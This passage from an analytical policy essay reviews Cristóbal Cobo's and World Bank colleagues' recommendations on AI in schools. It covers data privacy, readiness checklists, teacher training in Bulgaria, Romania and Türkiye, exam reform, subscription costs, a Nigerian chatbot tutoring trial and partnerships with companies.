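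Most of the detail is in the 2024 report, which represents the group's view rather than Cobo's alone. Molina and colleagues acknowledge that AI tutors depend on data about learners, which raises privacy concerns, and that the models can reproduce biases in their training data. They want transparency about how the data are used. Early warning systems need even more information, since they may combine academic records with families' social and economic circumstances. Chile introduced one nationwide in 2020, Peru has a system called Alerta Escuela, and Uruguay has developed AI models for the same purpose. The group asks for clear protocols on data sharing in such systems, protection against misuse, and efforts to find and reduce bias. They also ask for enough resources to support the pupils the systems identify, who would otherwise be labelled but not helped.

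Molina and colleagues favour secure agreements that let private AI platforms work with public education data, subject to strong privacy safeguards. They mention a Chilean platform through which public and private bodies share student data. They want clear guidelines on data rights, conflicts of interest and income from jointly created intellectual property in these partnerships. They do not say whether a company may train its models on pupils' essays, or whether it must delete the essays when the contract ends.

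The report also doesn't discuss consent by pupils or parents. In 2019, Cobo used word counts to show how little it means when an adult clicks "accept". Consent means even less at school, where attendance is compulsory and a parent who refuses the platform may cut a child off from the homework. Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, notes that school platforms offer basic services, such as virtual classrooms and storage, together with optional ones that can include AI tools and may come under different terms. A family that agrees to a virtual classroom could also get a chatbot. Schools and ministries have to set limits in their contracts, because individual families can't.

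The report's checklist puts little pressure on countries to adopt privacy and data protection rules for educational AI. Two of its twenty questions about readiness for AI in education are specifically about privacy and data protection, and each is worth two points. The checklist gives the maximum score as 32, but its scoring rules allow up to 39. A country with no privacy policies and no data protection rules for educational AI could still score 35, and the top band starts at 24.

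## The policies Cobo recommends to governments

A ministry can fill in the 2024 checklist by itself, but World Bank consultants carry out the Education AI Readiness Assessment. They interview people who work on AI in schools, read existing surveys and place the country at one of four stages. The Bank began these assessments with Bulgaria in 2025, according to its *Building Digital Skills-to-Jobs Pathways for Citizens, Teachers, and Students* (2026). Cobo's most specific advice to governments is in the post on the skills divide, which compares Bulgaria, Romania and Türkiye.

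### Tools ahead of skills

Cobo and colleagues conclude that AI tools are reaching schools faster than the skills to use them. The governments of Bulgaria, Türkiye and Romania have all invested heavily in infrastructure and written ambitious strategies, and many teachers are interested. In Bulgaria, more than 70% of teachers know of AI tools and about half have tried them. Türkiye has trained over 157,000 educators through a central online network, and Romania has trained nearly 83,000, almost half of its working teachers. But AI training is uneven and often theoretical, and even keen teachers lack steady help using AI in lessons.

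These figures count teachers who have heard of AI, tried it or taken a course, but they don't measure whether those teachers teach better. The Bulgarian percentages come from an existing survey of 1,463 teachers, which Spasova, Muñoz-Nájar and colleagues (2025) used in their country report. Chiran, Sava and Cobo (2026) explain in *Artificial Intelligence in Romania's Pre University Education* that the Romanian number counts the 82,796 teachers who have trained in digital pedagogy since 2024, and that AI was only part of that training. In an international survey a year earlier, 91% of Romanian teachers said they could use digital technology in lessons, but only 12% consistently used online exercises or tests.

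The Romanian report lists Cobo and Sava as authors, although they only guided it. In early 2026, the team interviewed 21 people, including seven from private technology providers, seven from charities and other non-governmental groups, and only one from a school, the head of a rural school. The team interviewed no classroom teachers or pupils, so its knowledge of Romanian lessons is second-hand. Bulgaria now has a broader source, a survey of 10,038 students, 1,767 teachers and 210 school leaders that the software industry's association ran for the education ministry, according to BTA's *Bulgarian Software Association Report Looks at Schools' Readiness for AI* (2026).

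Chiran and colleagues place Romania at "Emergent", the third of the four stages, which they define as having a coherent national strategy for AI in education, with dedicated funding. But they also write that Romania has no such strategy and that its schools have no budget for AI subscriptions. On those two points, Romania belongs a stage lower.

### Four priorities and two conditions

Cobo and colleagues want governments to shift investment towards skills. They set four priorities:

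- Schools should teach AI literacy across the curriculum.
- Teachers should get continuous, practical training, both before and after they qualify.
- Curricula and assessments should measure critical thinking and agency, which roughly means acting on one's own judgment.
- Governments should reduce inequality in access to both technology and skills.

For Romania, Chiran and colleagues propose teaching all pupils basic AI skills within their ordinary subjects and letting older pupils also choose technical courses. Teachers would earn credit for showing that they had used digital tools in class, and mentors would keep helping them after a course ended.

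Cobo and colleagues also say that governments should run randomised trials, or something equally rigorous, before they introduce a tool nationwide. They say governments need structured partnerships with companies, so that the technology serves teaching rather than commercial interest.

### Exams that reward memory

Romania's two decisive exams, at the end of eighth grade and at the end of school, mostly reward memorisation. Chiran and colleagues found that schools therefore treat digital projects as extras, especially in exam years. Cobo and colleagues see a similar problem in all three countries, where national exams rarely test critical thinking, judgment about information or ethical reasoning. Even training every teacher could change little, because sensible teachers prepare pupils for the exams they will sit.

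Carreira Piñeiro reports that Cobo, speaking in Santiago, called assessment unfinished business that recent changes in technology had left untouched. He also complained that schools stress products over processes, which is a different fault from testing memory and needs a different remedy. An exam question can test judgment instead of memory, but the examiner still sees only a finished answer. For example, a geography examiner could print a chatbot's explanation of a flood beside a table of rainfall, and ask pupils which of the chatbot's claims the table doesn't support. They could answer this in an exam hall without AI.

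Assessing how a pupil works requires looking at coursework, but a chatbot can write three drafts as easily as one, so drafts don't prove that the pupil did the work. A school could have pupils do part of a project in class and then explain their choices aloud. At ten minutes each, the explanations would take five hours for a class of thirty. National exams also need marks that are comparable between schools, and factual questions are cheap to mark and produce marks that are hard to dispute.

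Chiran and colleagues suggest a compromise. Pupils could use AI for drafting and data analysis in coursework, and teachers would mark their reasoning, checking and reflection. National exams would test the same abilities indirectly, through interpretation and problem-solving, with clear rules on when AI is allowed. They schedule this for 2027 to 2030, after new guidance and more teacher training. There is a good case for starting sooner, since exam reform changes what teachers do every week and doesn't require a ministry to buy AI. But only 51% of Romanian fifteen-year-olds reached the baseline in mathematics in PISA 2022, and harder questions won't help the others unless schools also teach them to reason.

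### The monthly bill

Cobo's comparison of AI to a utility bill fits Romania well. The country allocated over €1 billion, mostly from a European recovery plan, to digital infrastructure in schools, but none of it pays for AI subscriptions. If a subscription cost €20 a month, ten months for one pupil would use about a tenth of the basic school funding of about €2,050 per pupil. A school would probably get a discount, but it would still have to pay after the European money ran out. Many teachers therefore use free versions, or pay for a while and stop.

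In *Cartografías en borrador*, Cobo argues that free versions of AI services let people try them but not use them in depth, which is not enough for deep learning. Two pupils with identical laptops can therefore have unequal access, which a ministry won't notice if it only counts devices. For example, one pupil's parents may pay for a better model, while the other pupil reaches the free limit halfway through her homework.

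Chiran and colleagues would include software in the funding formula for schools and give support first to schools that are rural, serve Roma communities or have a high risk of dropout. This is fairer than making parents pay. It also commits a ministry to paying companies every year, so the ministry should first find out whether pupils learn more with the paid tools.

### A trial before a rollout

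A trial in Nigeria is an example of such evidence. In June and July 2024, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues at the World Bank tested an after-school English course in nine public schools in Benin City. In their paper, *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025), they thank Cobo for his support with the course, though he is not an author.

Pupils in the first year of senior secondary school, typically aged 15, could volunteer. A lottery put 657 of the volunteers on the course and 671 in a comparison group, which continued with normal lessons. The course had twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks. Pupils worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that ran on the GPT-4 model. A teacher gave them an opening prompt written to make the chatbot act as a tutor rather than simply supply answers. The teacher also walked around the room to keep them on task.

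Pupils on the course scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English than the comparison group, which would lift an average pupil above about 59% of that group. The difference was 0.31 on the whole test, which also covered AI and digital skills. Perhaps the most convincing result is a gain of 0.21 on the schools' own English exam, because that exam covered the whole year's work and the researchers had not designed it.

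De Simone and colleagues equate these gains with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. In the Human Capability Initiative's *Can AI Help Struggling Students?* (2026), Shwetlena Sabarwal and Saloni Bhatia of the World Bank cite the higher figure, "nearly two years of typical learning in just six weeks". That figure comes from the whole test, including the questions about AI, and the gain in English alone equals a year and a half. The conversion implies that an ordinary Nigerian school year adds only about 0.16 standard deviations, so the gains equal many months of schooling partly because pupils normally learn so little.

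The trial has serious limits:

- **Missing pupils.** Half of the comparison group and more than a third of the course group never took the final test. De Simone and colleagues corrected for the imbalance in several ways and still found a positive effect, but their main estimates rest on about 650 of the 1,328 pupils.
- **One large school.** Without the biggest school, the overall effect falls from 0.31 to 0.16 and is only weakly significant.
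- **Extra time.** The course gave pupils up to 18 more hours of supervised English, and the comparison group got nothing in its place. In the Turkish trial, where practice time was equal, a well-designed AI tutor brought no such gain.
- **Short duration.** De Simone and colleagues project gains of 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations from a full school year. This assumes that pupils would keep learning at the same rate for 36 weeks, and no ministry should budget on it.

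San Martin and Sajid (2025) reproduced every table and figure in the paper from its data and code. That makes a calculation error unlikely, but only a new trial could show whether the result holds elsewhere.

Pupils at every level gained in the trial, but those who already had better marks or came from better-off homes gained more. This is better evidence for Cobo's argument about the skills divide than anything in the post itself. The trial is less favourable to his point about free versions, since a free chatbot was good enough for this course. The course still cost about $48 per pupil, to write the materials, train the teachers and run the sessions.

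A ministry impressed by these results should pay for a larger trial before a national programme. The trial could include rural schools and a third group that gets the same extra hours with a teacher and books. De Simone and colleagues also suggest adding a group with human tutors. But trials are slow compared with changes in the technology. This one took place in mid-2024 and the paper appeared in May 2025, while companies replace their models every few months. Cobo and colleagues want rigorous trials, but they also write that speed matters as much as the choice of policy. Governments can reduce this conflict by testing a teaching method, such as having pupils work in pairs with a tutoring prompt and a teacher in the room, because the method should outlast any particular model.

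In their plan for Romania, Chiran and colleagues recommend pilots that check the technology, adapt it to Romanian and document the results before schools buy it. They don't ask for a comparison group, and without one a ministry can't tell what difference the technology made.

### Whether governments have a choice

Demanding trials makes sense only if a government is free to act on a bad result. The texts Cobo has signed differ on how much freedom governments have to do so.

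| Text | Date | On adopting AI |
|---|---|---|
| Molina and colleagues, with Cobo | 2024, written from March to June | Ignoring AI "is not an option", and a ban is neither possible nor advisable |
| Saavedra and colleagues, with Cobo | Undated, probably 2024 | Technological progress is "a wave we need to ride" |
| Cobo alone | November 2025 | Adoption is a political decision, and schools must always be able to decline |
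| Cobo and colleagues | Undated, probably 2026 | Without the capacity to monitor it, AI is "a very expensive gamble" |

Even the hopeful texts include caveats. Molina and colleagues advise Latin American governments to invest in connections and devices, train teachers to teach with AI as well as operate it, set up specialist teams in ministries, and write rules on ethics. They also admit that rigorous evidence is lacking, and recommend using AI for small, specific problems rather than to solve the whole learning crisis. Saavedra and colleagues give "a cautious and optimistic yes" to whether AI can narrow education gaps, on condition that everyone gets affordable connections and teachers get training. In *Separating the hype from reality*, another undated post, Wilichowski and Cobo recommend starting small and count knowing when not to use AI as part of AI literacy.

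Much of this advice is compatible with the essay. A government can accept that pupils will use chatbots at home, as Molina and colleagues do, and still let a school teach without them. In the essay, Cobo rejects both refusing AI on principle and treating its adoption as inevitable. The advice and the essay conflict mainly over how to describe the choice. Calling AI a wave implies that nobody can decide whether it comes. Cobo objects to this kind of language in the essay because people who think AI is coming whatever they do will stop discussing whether it is suitable, on what conditions and within what limits.

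The texts differ partly because they have different audiences. Groups at a development bank wrote the 2024 texts for governments whose pupils often can't read a simple passage, while in the essay Cobo could speak for himself to readers of an education magazine. He was already sceptical of technology companies in 2019, so the essay can't reflect a sudden change of mind. But the joint texts have changed too. In 2024 Molina and colleagues urged governments to act at once, and about two years later Cobo and colleagues warned against "a race to deploy more tools". As evidence of harm has accumulated, it has probably become easier for Cobo to express his own caution in the Bank's texts, though the documents don't show who persuaded whom.

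In practice, the policy advice still conflicts with Cobo's right to decline AI, which is missing from both the four priorities and the Romanian recommendations. Each higher stage of the readiness ladder means more AI, and at the top AI is fully integrated into education. Norway, with its near ban for younger pupils, has no obvious place on the ladder, and a ministry that decided against AI after careful thought would look unready.

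In January 2026, Brookings found that the risks of AI to students currently outweigh the benefits, which gives governments a reason to take that option seriously. The researchers consulted 505 students, teachers, parents, education leaders and technologists in 50 countries, reviewed more than 400 studies and convened a panel of experts. They argue that the risks differ in kind from the benefits because the risks undermine children's basic development. For instance, better teaching materials can't have their full effect if pupils and teachers stop trusting each other.

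The researchers based this on judgment rather than measurement, and they describe their work as a first look. They also set out to find what could go wrong, so it is unsurprising that they found many risks. Still, they share Cobo's objection to treating adoption as progress in itself, and cite a study of 2.5 million fifteen-year-olds in 82 countries that linked the spread of 3G mobile internet to lower test scores.

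If Brookings is right that the risks of AI in schools currently outweigh the benefits, most of Cobo and colleagues' advice still holds. AI literacy, teacher training and better exams would be worth having even in a school that used no AI in lessons. The exception is equal access, because paying for every pupil's subscription would expose more pupils to those risks. Governments should therefore make subsidies depend on trial results, and spend first on teaching the reading and reasoning that pupils need in any case.

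### Partnerships with companies

Cobo warns in the essay that AI may leave teachers subordinate to commercial platforms. Recommending partnerships with the companies that own those platforms is in tension with that warning, and the World Bank's work in Bulgaria adds to the tension. The Bank says it is working there with the IFC, the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies, to explore private education technology and identify AI tools that could be used more widely.

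Romania shows how close the relationship can become. Chiran and colleagues thank Google Romania's country director and the founder of Adservio, a school software company. They judge that SARO, an assistant backed by a partnership with Google, has strong potential to spread, as does Adservio's own assistant, which was still a trial version in 12 schools. They propose a permanent national taskforce to approve guidance and choose a list of vetted tools. They name Adservio among the companies that should belong to it, so Adservio would help decide whether schools should use its own product.

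The case for partnerships is practical. Few ministries could build a chatbot as good as the commercial ones, and Romanian pupils already use assistants such as SARO through WhatsApp without their schools' involvement. If a government refuses to deal with companies, those pupils are left with whatever terms the companies set. Romanian providers may have to negotiate a separate agreement with each school, and a village head teacher without a lawyer has little bargaining power. A national contract could secure better prices and stronger protection for everyone.

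Much therefore depends on what "structured" means, and Cobo and colleagues say little about it. They describe ETKİM, a Turkish hub where government, industry and educators design tools together, as a model worth studying, but give no results from it. Besides their rules on conflicts of interest, Molina and colleagues ask for performance targets tied to what students achieve. A government could also let companies advise the taskforce but not vote on the list, have independent researchers run the trials, and ensure that schools keep their records and lesson materials when they leave a contract. The last of these matters most for Cobo's right to decline, because a school that can't do without its records and materials would otherwise have to keep using the platform.
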